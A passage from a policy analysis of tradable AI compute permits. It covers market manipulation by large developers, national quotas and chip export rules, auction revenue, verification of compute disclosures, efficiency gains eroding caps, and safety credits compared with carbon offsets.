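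Europe's stated reason for giving companies free permits was to stop them moving to countries without a carbon price. Bruegel reports that these permits covered more than 90 per cent of industrial emissions, with little effective distinction between industries at high and low risk of leaving. A government worried about AI developers moving abroad could make the same mistake by giving free permits to every developer that warns it might leave.

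### A developer large enough to move the price

The independence result fails when one company can change the price by limiting how many permits it buys or sells. Hahn (1984) modelled this case in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, and Montero (2009) explains and extends the model in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*. In Hahn's model, one large company decides how many permits to buy or sell, and many small companies take the resulting price as given.

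Suppose A starts with $a$ permits and sells $x$ of them. B and C would use 40 units between them without a cap, and they hold the other $80 - a$ permits. They therefore have to give up $a - 40 - x$ units, and given their costs the price is

$$p(x) = \frac{a - 40 - x}{10}.$$

Every permit that A sells lowers the price of all the others it sells. It chooses $x$ to maximise its sales revenue minus the cost of its own cuts:

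$$p(x)\,x - \frac{(60 - a + x)^2}{20}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{2a - 100}{3}.$$

A negative $x$ means that A buys. If A starts with exactly 50 permits, the number it would use in a competitive market, it doesn't trade and has no reason to manipulate the price. This is Hahn's main result. If A starts with all 80, it sells only 20:

| | Competitive market | A holds back |
|---|---|---|
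| Permits A sells | 30 | 20 |
| Price | \$1 million | \$2 million |
| Compute used by A | 50 | 60 |
| Compute used by B | 24 | 18 |
| Compute used by C | 6 | 2 |
| Total cost of cutting back | \$10 million | \$20 million |

A goes back to using 60 units, as if there were no cap, and C has almost nothing left. The total cost doubles. But A is \$15 million better off, because it earns \$40 million instead of \$30 million from its sales and saves the \$5 million it would have lost by cutting back.

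A large buyer distorts the market in the opposite direction. Under benchmarking, A starts with 32 permits and would buy 18 more in a competitive market. Here it buys only 12, which pushes the price down to \$400,000 and makes C's 16 free permits worth \$6.4 million instead of \$16 million. Grandfathering distorts the price less, because A's 48 permits are close to the 50 it needs, and the price falls only to about \$930,000. Grandfathering therefore gives A the least reason to manipulate the market, although it also favours A the most.

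An auction doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Montero shows that a large company can stay out of the auction and buy from the others afterwards. B and C need only 40 permits, so if A doesn't bid, 40 are left over and the auction price could fall to zero. A could then buy those 40 for almost nothing. It would have to give up 20 units of compute, at a cost of \$20 million, but buying 50 permits and giving up 10 units would have cost it \$55 million. A minimum auction price, with unsold permits returned to the authority, would make this strategy much less attractive.

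Montero proposes an auction in which bidders do best by bidding honestly. All bidders first pay the same price per permit, and the authority then gives each one a rebate. After the rebate, each bidder has paid only what its purchase cost the others. In the example, A's first 40 permits cost B and C nothing, since B and C could not have used them, and its last 10 cost them \$5 million. A would get a rebate of \$45 million on a bill of \$50 million. By the same calculation, B would pay \$7 million for 24 permits and C about \$4.9 million for 6.

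This auction puts the permits where they are worth most, but it is hard to defend as fair. A pays \$100,000 per permit and C pays about \$810,000. The authority collects about \$17 million instead of \$80 million. Montero found a similar pattern when he simulated the auction for five polluters on a Chilean river. The rebates ranged from \$38 for the smallest source to \$577,913 for a paper mill.

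Hahn's model may not describe frontier AI well, because it has one large company and many small ones, whereas several AI developers might be large enough to affect the permit price. Montero acknowledges that theory gives weak predictions for markets of that kind. The evidence from pollution markets is mixed. Four companies received 43 per cent of the permits in the first years of the American sulphur market, and two studies found no sign that they manipulated it. On the Fox River in Wisconsin, where only a few mills and treatment plants could trade water-pollution permits, only one trade is recorded. A compute market among frontier developers would have about as few traders as the Fox River market.

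### Buying permits to keep rivals out

A leading developer may buy permits it has no use for to keep a competitor out of a market. Suppose a new AI service would earn A \$20 million if A were the only supplier. If C also entered the market, A would earn \$8 million and C would earn \$7 million. C would therefore pay at most \$7 million for the 6 permits it needs to enter. A would lose \$12 million if C entered, so it would pay up to that much to keep C out. A can outbid C and leave the permits idle.

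The result doesn't depend on these exact figures. Competition normally reduces the total profit in a market, so a sole supplier loses more from a rival's entry than the rival gains. Keeping rivals out is harder if there are many possible entrants or plenty of spare permits, because A would have to keep buying.

Montero credits Misiolek and Elder with first pointing out, in 1989, that a large company might hold on to permits to raise its rivals' costs. He doubts that this changes trading very much. A company that dominates its product market also tends to produce less to raise its prices, which frees some of its permits for sale. In his numerical example, the two effects cancel, and the large company trades exactly as many permits as it would in a competitive market.

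But in Montero's model, companies can produce a little less when permits are expensive. A developer training a frontier model may not have that option, because a training run with half the necessary compute may produce nothing that customers want. A rival that is a few permits short could lose the whole product, which makes buying those permits much more attractive to A. Competition law may forbid this, but C could easily run out of money before a court case ends.

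### Holding limits, reserves and expiry

An authority could limit how many permits one company may hold. In Hahn's example, a limit of 50 would solve the problem completely, but the authority doesn't know in advance that 50 is the right number. A limit of 40 would force A to give up 20 units, at a cost of \$20 million, while B and C gave up nothing. That is as expensive as letting A manipulate the market, though the authority might still choose 40 if it cared more about the size of the largest developer than about cost. Either limit would have to cover subsidiaries and close partners, or A could hold permits under several names.

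A reserve would protect newcomers more directly. The authority could keep back 8 of the 80 permits and offer them to new developers at the last auction price, so that A couldn't outbid them. If nobody claimed the permits by the middle of the year, the authority would auction them to everyone. It would also have to stop newcomers from reselling reserve permits straight away, or A could pay a front company to collect them.

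Expiry dates make hoarding harder. When companies can store permits, Montero explains, a large holder can release them slowly and keep the price high for years. In a numerical example in which one company starts with the entire stock of extra permits, the opening price is 55 per cent above the competitive level and total costs are 28 per cent higher. A large buyer adds only about 7 per cent to costs, because sellers who expect a higher price later will wait. Sellers would lose that protection if permits expired, because they could no longer wait.

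A one-year permit can also go unused all year. The authority could take back idle permits before the year ends, auction them, and pay the company the proceeds. This would be better than confiscating them without payment, because a company facing confiscation might run worthless computations to keep its permits. Company A would lose the power to exclude company C but would have no reason to waste electricity.

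### Shares for countries

How permits are divided between countries depends largely on whether states or people get equal shares. Suppose four countries have a combined population of 800 million. Developers A and B are in the first country, C is in the second, and the other two have no AI developers.

| | Population | Permits, equal by country | Permits, equal by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country (A and B) | 300 million | 20 | 30 |
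| Second country (C) | 100 million | 20 | 10 |
| Third country | 350 million | 20 | 35 |
| Fourth country | 50 million | 20 | 5 |

If every country gets an equal share, each resident of the fourth country gets seven times as much as each resident of the third. That is hard to justify if the permits are meant to compensate people for risk, because living in a small country doesn't put a person in more danger.

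If every government sells its permits in one market, dividing the permits equally by population has the same result as a single auction whose revenue is shared equally among everyone. But governments can hold permits back. Montero notes that the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a fifth of the permits for industrialised countries and the United States a third, and that a country could raise the world price by taxing its permit exports. In the example, the third country could behave as A does when A starts with too many permits.

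Gajevic Sayegh, in *Climate Justice and Carbon Pricing*, objects to equal shares of a carbon budget on several grounds. Dividing the budget among people alive today ignores future generations and the much larger past emissions of rich countries. It also assumes that people need the right to emit, when they need energy, which can come from clean sources. He would first set targets for cutting emissions, then use the revenue from carbon pricing to help poorer countries.

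The point about energy applies well to AI. A country without developers has little use for permission to train a frontier model. Its people need access to the medicine, education and other services that AI may provide, and protection from its dangers. Selling the country's permits would help pay for both, but a share of the revenue from an auction run by someone else would also help.

American controls on chip exports have been the nearest thing so far to national compute quotas. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers. According to Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, close allies such as Britain and Canada faced few controls, countries in the middle tier could import only limited quantities of chips without special licences, and those in the bottom tier could import none. The Trump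 administration rescinded the rule in May.

In March 2026 officials were debating a replacement. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, the draft tied conditions to the size of the order:

- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster.
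- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the American government.
- For up to 200,000, American officials might also inspect the site.
- Above that, the foreign country might have to invest in American data centres or offer security guarantees.

The draft was not final. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules but said they would not resemble Biden's.

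These quotas limited how many chips a country could buy, not how much computing it could do. Countries couldn't trade them, so a country that needed fewer chips than its limit gained nothing from the unused portion. The United States set other countries' limits while leaving its own companies free to buy as many chips as they liked. The Biden rule favored countries close to the United States, and Reuters reports that it aimed to keep much of the new AI infrastructure there.

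The 2026 draft comes closer to selling quota in exchange for investment. Tom's Hardware reports that a recent deal required the United Arab Emirates to invest a dollar in American infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home, which effectively doubled the price. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, thought the draft could help stop smuggling to China but worried that the administration would use such broad licensing as leverage over its allies. There may be good security reasons to control who gets the chips, but they don't explain why the payments should go to the country that already has the largest AI industry.

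### Who should get the auction money

If the authority auctions the permits, at least three groups have a serious claim to the revenue: citizens of the country that holds the auction, countries without AI industries, and the developers. The developers' claim is the weakest. Gajevic Sayegh discusses a proposal to compensate polluters so that nobody loses from a carbon price, and sees its main advantage as political. Even that advantage is uncertain, because Australian voters disliked the idea. A temporary payment to a small developer that the cap would bankrupt might be reasonable, but compensating all developers in full would amount to grandfathering.

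Citizens have a better claim, particularly if AI replaces much of their work. Under Plan A, they would receive the auction revenue as a dividend, and British Columbia has shown that a government can return all the money from a carbon tax to the public. Gajevic Sayegh worries that such payments weaken the incentive to buy less of whatever has become expensive. An equal payment avoids most of this problem, because the amount each person receives doesn't depend on how much they use.

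A national dividend pays nothing to foreigners, though. Growiec and colleagues point out that in a country behind the technological frontier, part of the income from AI and machines may go to owners abroad. Its residents could lose their jobs to foreign AI systems and have no share in the permits that let companies build them. Plan A's American robot permits would bring in about \$47,000 per person if the money were shared among Americans, but about \$2,000 per person if it were shared among everyone in the world.

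The strength of the foreigners' claim depends on why the authority set the cap. If it wanted to limit the strain that data centres put on local power supplies, the people living nearby should come first. But people everywhere bear the risk of a global catastrophe, so if the authority wanted to limit that risk, a border is no reason to pay only some of them. Gajevic Sayegh argues that whoever imposes an impermissible risk owes compensation even before any harm occurs. This argument is especially persuasive for a catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to compensate afterwards.

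But people who are compensated haven't necessarily consented, and a government that accepts the money doesn't necessarily speak for the people it governs. It would therefore be better to spend the revenue first on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them, as Christoph proposes, than to hand out only cash. Those countries could then check whether the cap was working and object if it wasn't. The rest could be divided equally among individuals. Many voters in the auctioning country would probably resist sending most of the revenue abroad, so a treaty might have to start with a smaller fixed fraction.

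Whoever gets the money will also have an interest in the size of the cap. With the costs assumed for A, B and C, tightening the cap from 80 to 45 would raise revenue from \$80 million to about \$127 million. Tightening it to 20 would reduce revenue to about \$88 million. If 20 were the safe level, a finance ministry or a public that relied on the dividend would have a reason to argue for 45. The body that sets the cap should therefore not depend on the proceeds, and governments should not promise people a fixed income from them.

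## Measuring and verifying compute

A compute cap of 120 units does not work if developers use 160 and report 120. Every limit on compute depends on honest measurement, but a tradable limit depends on it more, because a developer can underreport its use and sell the quota it appears to have left.

### When a seller misreports

Suppose developers A and B hold 60 permits each and may not trade. Each uses 60 units of compute, but A reports only 20. The false report changes nothing, since A has kept to its quota and total use is 120. Underreporting helps A only if it wants to use more than 60 units.

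If the developers can trade, the same false report frees 40 of A's permits on paper. A sells them to B, which uses 100 units and reports honestly, while A goes on using 60. Both companies have now used the same 40 permits, so actual use is 160 while recorded use is 120. At a price of 2 per permit, A has earned 80 without reducing its use. Even a developer that doesn't want to exceed its quota therefore has a reason to lie. Checking B won't reveal the problem, because B's use matches its permits.

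If the authority catches A a year later, somebody has to bear the loss. The authority could cancel B's 40 permits, but B bought them in good faith and may already have finished its training run. It could instead take 40 permits from A's next allocation, which would bring total use back to the cap over the two years. That seems fairer, though it wouldn't undo anything dangerous that happened in the meantime.

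If a permit costs $p$, the chance of detection is $d$ and the penalty for each missing permit is $F$, honesty is cheaper when

$$d \times F > p.$$

If a permit costs \$1 million and a violation has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed \$10 million per missing permit to deter cheating. A developer that expects to win the race to a far more capable system might still risk the fine, so the authority can't rely on large fines to make up for weak detection.

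### The sulphur dioxide standard

The American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which Congress created in 1990 and which began operating in 1995, is an example of good verification. Coal-fired power stations had to install monitors in their smokestacks that continuously measured the concentration of the gas and the flow of exhaust. Multiplying the two gives the amount emitted. The stations sent hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every quarter and regularly tested their monitors against independent measurements. When a monitor failed, the company had to fill the gap with substitute figures, which became less favourable as outages grew longer or more frequent, so missing data tended to increase the number of permits the company had to give up.

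The penalties were automatic. A company that ended the year short of permits owed \$2,000 in 1990 dollars for each missing ton, and lost the same number of permits from the following year. The EPA didn't have to prove that anyone had meant to cheat. Permits rarely cost more than about \$200 in the 1990s, so the fine alone was roughly ten times the price of a permit. The EPA reported full compliance in the first year, and compliance stayed close to 100 per cent afterwards.

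Compute is harder to monitor than sulphur dioxide because its purpose often matters. A ton of sulphur dioxide from a power plant counts the same however the electricity is used, so the EPA didn't need to know the use. A meter on a data centre could support a cap on total computing, but it couldn't enforce a cap on research, because its readings don't distinguish experiments that make AI more capable from answers to customers' questions.

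### How a compute disclosure works

Verified compute allocation disclosures are meant to supply that missing information. In Larsen and Dean's design, a company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the chip type and the time. Depending on the job, it also records who ran it and which model and input data it used. If an AI agent started a research job, the entry points to that agent and to any jobs that followed, so that an auditor can trace a chain of automated work.

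The company then converts all its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio can change the result a great deal. Suppose a company does its research on 40 new chips and serves customers on 100 H100s, all running for the same time. Research takes 50 per cent of its compute if a new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and 62 per cent if it counts as 4. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their conversion ratios, so that outsiders could at least redo the calculation.

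Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. Customer traffic counts towards capabilities if it later feeds into training, which raises the total in Larsen and Dean's example from 64 to 66 per cent. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because of spare machines, breakdowns or new equipment not yet in use. Idle compute is 7 per cent in the example, nearly half the proposed 15 per cent cap, so auditors would have to check it about as carefully as research.

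The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the sample comes from 30 independent draws weighted by compute, a project that uses 10 per cent of the compute in this class has about a 96 per cent chance of appearing in a given report. A project that uses 1 per cent has only a 26 per cent chance, but if it ran all year it would almost certainly appear in at least one of the 26 reports.

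Larsen and Dean would first put these figures in the safety framework that developers must publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. They would then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability. Companies' financial disclosures already reveal a little about how they use compute. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing showed that most of its computing capacity doesn't serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). An auditor would need much more information to enforce a research cap, but investors can sue over the statement if it is false.

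Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the company claims and that the company has no compute beyond that. The second task is probably harder, because even a perfect log covers only the machines connected to it.

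Lifland argues that nearly every serious proposal for slowing AI needs both checks. One alternative to a research cap is a deployment lag, under which a company may only use models that are at least, say, six months old to do AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and ideally would combine the two. A lag still requires verification, because an auditor must make sure that no newer model is doing research on hidden machines.

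### An error of 6 per cent

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to get around it. Evasion is possible at several points, and they warn that it could happen without the leadership's knowledge or without anyone lying outright. But they expect the disclosures to prompt a lot of internal checking, since chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't signing something false. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under significant pressure.

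Their summary doesn't state what the 6 per cent is a share of. The disclosure breaks down all of a company's compute, so it probably means 6 percentage points of that total. A company with a 15 per cent cap could then devote 21 per cent of its compute to research, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allows. If the error is instead 6 per cent of the research compute itself, research would take up only 15.9 per cent of the total.

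| | No error | 6% of research compute | 6% of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share used for research | 15% | 15.9% | 21% |
| Time for research compute to return to its old level | 12.6 months | 12.1 months | 9.6 months |

The second row assumes, as before, that the company starts with 64 per cent of its compute in research and that its total compute doubles every six months. Even on the worse reading, the cap would delay the company by more than nine months. An error of that size would be tolerable in a temporary measure to gain time, but very poor by the standards of the sulphur market.

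Trade would make the same error more harmful, because the developer that most wants to race could in effect buy the other developers' room to hide research. Suppose developers A, B and C each have 100 units of compute and 15 research permits, and each can hide 6 units of research. Without trade, none of them can do more than 21 units of research. With trade, A and C can each sell 6 permits to B and still do 15 units of research by hiding 6. B can then do 27 units within its permits, and 33 if it also hides 6.

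### Operations, chip-hours, chips or electricity

An authority has to choose what one permit allows. Permits could count operations, hours on a standard chip, chips themselves or electricity:

| Unit | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Records of the job itself | Operations vary in numerical precision |
| Chip-hours | Billing and usage logs | Chips differ in speed and in how busy they are |
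| Chips | A physical count | A count doesn't show how anyone uses them |
| Electricity | A meter at the site | Newer chips do more with the same power |

Operations come closest to what the authority cares about, because they measure the size of a training run, but outsiders usually have to infer them from other measurements. Suppose a chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the software achieves 40 per cent of that. A training run of $10^{27}$ operations would then take about 700 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the run would use about 1 terawatt-hour of electricity. Raising the 40 per cent to 50 would cut the run to about 560 million chip-hours, so the same permit in chip-hours would allow a quarter more operations.

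Chip-hours still look like the most practical unit, because companies already record them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can probably use the data they already hold to measure how much compute a job consumed and to tell large-scale training from inference. But providers can't confirm what data went into a model, or whether a particular safety test took place, without access to the customer's code and data. Independence is also a problem, because many leading developers run their own data centres or have close ties to a cloud company. A provider that owns part of a developer, or depends on it for revenue, has a conflict of interest in inspecting it.

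The other units are useful as cross-checks. If a developer reports 700 million chip-hours but its meters show twice the electricity those hours should need, the auditor knows something is wrong, though not what. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists chip counts, energy use and computing capacity among the things inspectors could track.

Counting compute can also discourage safer methods, since they may need more of it. The AI Futures Project points out that in a regime based on risk assessments, companies would have a reason to agree on algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient. Under a compute cap they would have the opposite incentive, because the safer algorithms would need ten times as many permits. But the Project expects a regime based on subjective judgements of risk to be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

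### Research with two effects

Much research makes AI systems both safer and more capable. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want and makes it a better product. The authority will sometimes be wrong whether it classifies such work as safety research or capabilities research.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three tests for a good definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. It should still do so when companies adjust or relabel their work. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how the definition classifies a given activity. They note that a definition covering everything an AI company does would pass all three tests but leave no compute for safety research or for giving the public access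 to models. They therefore exclude some narrowly defined safety work and product development, and treat doubtful cases as capabilities research. The classification of work that needs very little compute hardly matters.

This is sensible if the aim is to slow AI down, but it also restricts some safety research. A safety team whose work might also improve a model has to compete for the same 15 per cent as teams building the next model. If permits were tradable at \$1 million each, a manager who reclassified 3 units of borderline research as safety work would free \$3 million worth of permits to sell. A broad definition would leave fewer such opportunities, because only projects clearly free of capability gains would be exempt from the cap.

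### Why a fixed cap loosens

Suppose the authority solved all these problems and measured compute perfectly. A fixed cap would still weaken each year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor $g$ each year, a run of fixed size $K$ does after $t$ years what once needed

$$K \times g^t.$$

If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a capped run does what once took nine times the compute. To hold capability steady, the authority would have to cut the number of permits by two thirds every year.

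Estimates of $g$ vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models released up to 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range five to 14 months). That is a factor of about 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4.

| Efficiency gain per year | Equivalent size of a capped run after two years | Cut in permits needed each year | A cap of 120 after two years |
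|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 45% | 37 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 67% | 13 |
| 4 times | 16 times | 75% | 7.5 |
| 5.3 times | 28 times | 81% | 4.3 |

These estimates may already be too low, because they predate much of the recent use of AI systems in AI research. The cap is also very sensitive to errors in the estimate. If the authority assumed an annual factor of 3 and the true factor was 4, capped runs would become about 1.8 times as powerful after two years and more than four times as powerful after five years.

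A cap measured in electricity use would have to shrink even faster. If chips also performed 40 per cent more operations per kilowatt-hour each year, the factor of 3 would become 4.2, and the annual cut would rise from 67 to 76 per cent.

Letting companies save permits would cause a further problem. At a factor of 3 a year, a permit saved for two years would do as much as nine permits could have done when the authority issued it. A developer could save permits in years when it needed few and use them all on one enormous run. The authority could prevent this by making permits expire, or by counting each saved permit as a third of a permit after one year and a ninth after two.

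A tight cap might also slow improvements in efficiency, because researchers use compute to test new ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which spending on compute drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows that progress too. They assume that software cannot keep accelerating without more hardware, but many people fear that it could.

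*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic innovation dramatically. The paper estimates the compute needed to develop 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even under very strict limits. But among innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled each year, so a fixed cap might restrict innovation more in future than it would have in the past.

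It also matters which compute the cap covers. Lifland warns that if the authority limits large training runs but not the compute used for research, unused software improvements will pile up. Rivals could steal these improvements. They could also cause a sudden jump in capability when the authority approves a larger run, so the cap would become more dangerous to lift the longer it lasted.

Efficiency gains also put dangerous capabilities within reach of new developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can reach a given performance, from a performance effect, in which developers can achieve more with the compute they have. A permit scheme has to deal with both. If it covers only training runs above $10^{27}$ operations and efficiency triples each year, after four years a run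 of about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations could produce a model as capable as one that originally needed $10^{27}$, and the scheme would not cover it. Lowering the threshold would bring in many smaller companies whose data centres are harder to find. A compute cap can therefore work well for some years and then become steadily more expensive to enforce.

### Measuring progress directly

The authority could adjust the cap more accurately if it could measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a developer reached last year's score with a third of the compute, the authority would have direct evidence that efficiency had tripled.

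The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but raises two problems. Scores aren't easily comparable between companies that train on different data or divide text into different units. Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason at length. A permit authority that relied on perplexity alone would have left the cap almost unchanged over that period.

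*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends a more modest role for compute, as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine closely. Regulators would update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, would go further and base regulation on how people use a system and what data it was trained on, since a small model in a sensitive setting can do more harm than a large one. This is a good objection to using compute as the only test of risk, but it doesn't offer a better unit for trading because, according to Heim and colleagues, a provider can't check training data without looking inside the customer's work.

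### Verification in late 2026

In November 2026, verified compute disclosures were still a proposal. The closest thing to an inspector inside the companies was the embedded evaluator that Amodei called for in September. Holland & Knight mention METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as the kind of organisation he has in mind. Such an evaluator could compare the logs with what the staff are working on. But a permit market would need every evaluator to use the same conversion ratios and definitions. Otherwise, a permit would allow more research after a strictly audited company sold it to a leniently audited one.

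Governments have begun to ask who is using large amounts of compute. An American rule issued on 16 November requires a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The government will treat a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as a potential violator, much as companies in the sulphur market had to pay for missing data. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about a fifth of its compute through remote access, so a national cap there would miss that fifth if it ignored machines rented abroad. The rule covers who rents the chips, not what they do with them, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

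Hardware could eventually do some of the auditors' work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and devices that monitor the traffic between chips, which engineers could add to existing data centres. These can show that a large job is running but not what it computes. Future chips might be able to prove more. The most optimistic experts estimate that a system could be ready for production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Even on the optimistic estimate, it would take a few more years for such chips to make up enough of the world's supply. The Institute for Progress recommends a verification consortium, hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data centre, which would reduce some of the uncertainty through practical experience.

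All of this reduces privacy. Larsen and Dean's logs would include transcripts of customers' conversations, except where the developer has agreed to keep no record. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to insist on such agreements, but an auditor then has less evidence for classifying their jobs. Research logs would also show which ideas a company is pursuing, and a leak could be very valuable to a rival. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, Pachocki acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

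Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, could reduce how much private data an audit exposes. The developer and the auditor agree on a program, each supplies private data, and both learn only the result. The Board cautions that this is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state. It also suggests neutral data centres that rival countries build and guard together. These might suit a treaty but would be a heavy burden for ordinary commercial work.

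How intrusive verification must be depends mainly on what the authority wants to know. Billing records, meters and physical inspections may be enough to check a company's total compute or find a very large training run. To check how much of that compute went to capabilities research, auditors need to know what people and AI agents were doing with the machines. A market in total compute would therefore be much easier to police than a market in research compute, but it would do less to target the research that worries Larsen and Dean.

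## When one developer's safety work can count for another's

An authority that enforces a compute cap has to measure what developers did. Running a market in safety credits also requires it to judge whether their work made anything safer and whether they would have done it without the payment, and no log or meter records either of these.

Before anyone could trade a safety credit, meaning a certified unit of safety work beyond a set baseline, the rules would have to settle four things:

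- what one credit certifies, such as an amount of compute spent on safety research, a published result or a measured reduction in risk
- the baseline, meaning the amount of work that earns the seller nothing
- who certifies the work, and who pays the certifier
- who makes up the shortfall if the credit proves worthless

The baseline is the hardest of these. Suppose the law requires $R$ units of safety work, a developer does $W$, and it would have done $N$ without any payment. Its real surplus is

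$$W - \max(R, N).$$

An authority can check $W$ and $R$ but can only guess at $N$, so it will be tempted to issue $W - R$ credits. If $N$ is larger than $R$, $N - R$ of those credits stand for work that would have happened anyway.

### A minimum share for open research

The closest existing proposal comes from the AI Futures Project. In August 2026 it suggested that frontier developers use a minimum share of their compute for safety research that they publish, or donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. If the share were 25 per cent, for example, another 70 per cent would go to serving customers and 5 per cent would be left for capabilities research. The government would start the safety share at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect used it all to make their models more capable, and raise it once the rules worked.

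Requiring developers to publish their safety work is meant to spare the regulator from judging what counts as safety work, which is difficult when so much research also improves capabilities. Suppose a developer spends 10 units of its safety compute on an experiment that makes its models more capable. If it could keep the result secret, it would gain a lead over its rivals. If it has to publish the code and results, its rivals get the same improvement without using any of their own compute. The developer therefore has little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research, and an auditor mainly has to check that the work was published.

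Full openness would make some of the research less useful. A company that had to publish everything would keep its production code and best algorithms out of its safety experiments, and results from older or simpler models may not apply to the ones people use. The Project would therefore exempt code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask an auditor for permission to withhold more. But each exemption requires some of the judgement that openness was meant to replace. The Project also seriously considers an alternative design, in which auditors decide whether the work is safety research and estimate how much the company's own models would gain from it.

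Even honest safety research helps capabilities. The companies could spend 5 per cent of compute directly on capabilities research, and the Project assumed in its modelling that spillover from the 25 per cent for safety research would be worth another 5 per cent.

A larger gap is that openness doesn't guarantee good research. A company that resents the requirement could publish many useless experiments. Without trading, it would be wasting its own compute, but if it could sell credits for those experiments, other developers would be paying it to run them.

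### From 65 units to 50

Suppose developers A and B each have 100 units of compute and must use at least 25 for safety. A would use 40 anyway, and B would use only the minimum.

| Units of compute spent on safety | No trade | A sells B 15 credits | B donates 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| By A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| By B | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| By an outside group | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 50 | 65 |

When A sells its 15 surplus units to B as credits, B cuts its own safety work to 10 units. Both companies comply, but total safety work falls from 65 units to 50 because A's credits are not additional, meaning A would have done the work without the payment. B can use the 15 units it frees for other work, perhaps capabilities research.

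If A would have spent only 25 without the payment but spent 40 because of it, the total would be 50 with or without the sale. So even when every credit is additional, trading doesn't increase the amount of safety work. It can only make the work cheaper or better, if A gets more out of a unit of compute than B does. If A would have spent 32 without the payment, 8 of the 15 credits are additional and the sale lowers the total from 57 to 50.

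With trade, the minimum applies to the two developers' average instead of to each developer. The authority could respond by raising the minimum to 32.5. A would then have 7.5 credits to sell, B would spend 25, and the total would be 65 again. But to choose that number, the authority would have to know how much A planned to do voluntarily, which A would now have a reason to understate. The authority could instead give A a personal baseline of 40. That would punish A for having been careful, and other developers would learn to do less safety work before the authority set their baselines.

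The donation in the last column avoids most of this trouble. B gives 15 units of its own compute to an outside group, so the total stays at 65, whereas a buyer of credits pays money and keeps its compute. A donation can still fail if the group was about to rent the same compute with a grant, or if B chooses a group it expects not to publish anything that would embarrass B.

### What happened to carbon credits

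Carbon offsets work much like safety credits, and researchers have tested many of them. Each carbon credit is meant to represent a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. They accepted only randomised trials and observational studies with a credible comparison, such as similar forests outside the project. Their estimates cover 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. Probably only about 16 per cent of these credits represented real reductions.

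| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No significant effect found |
| Forest management in the United States | No significant effect found |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% |

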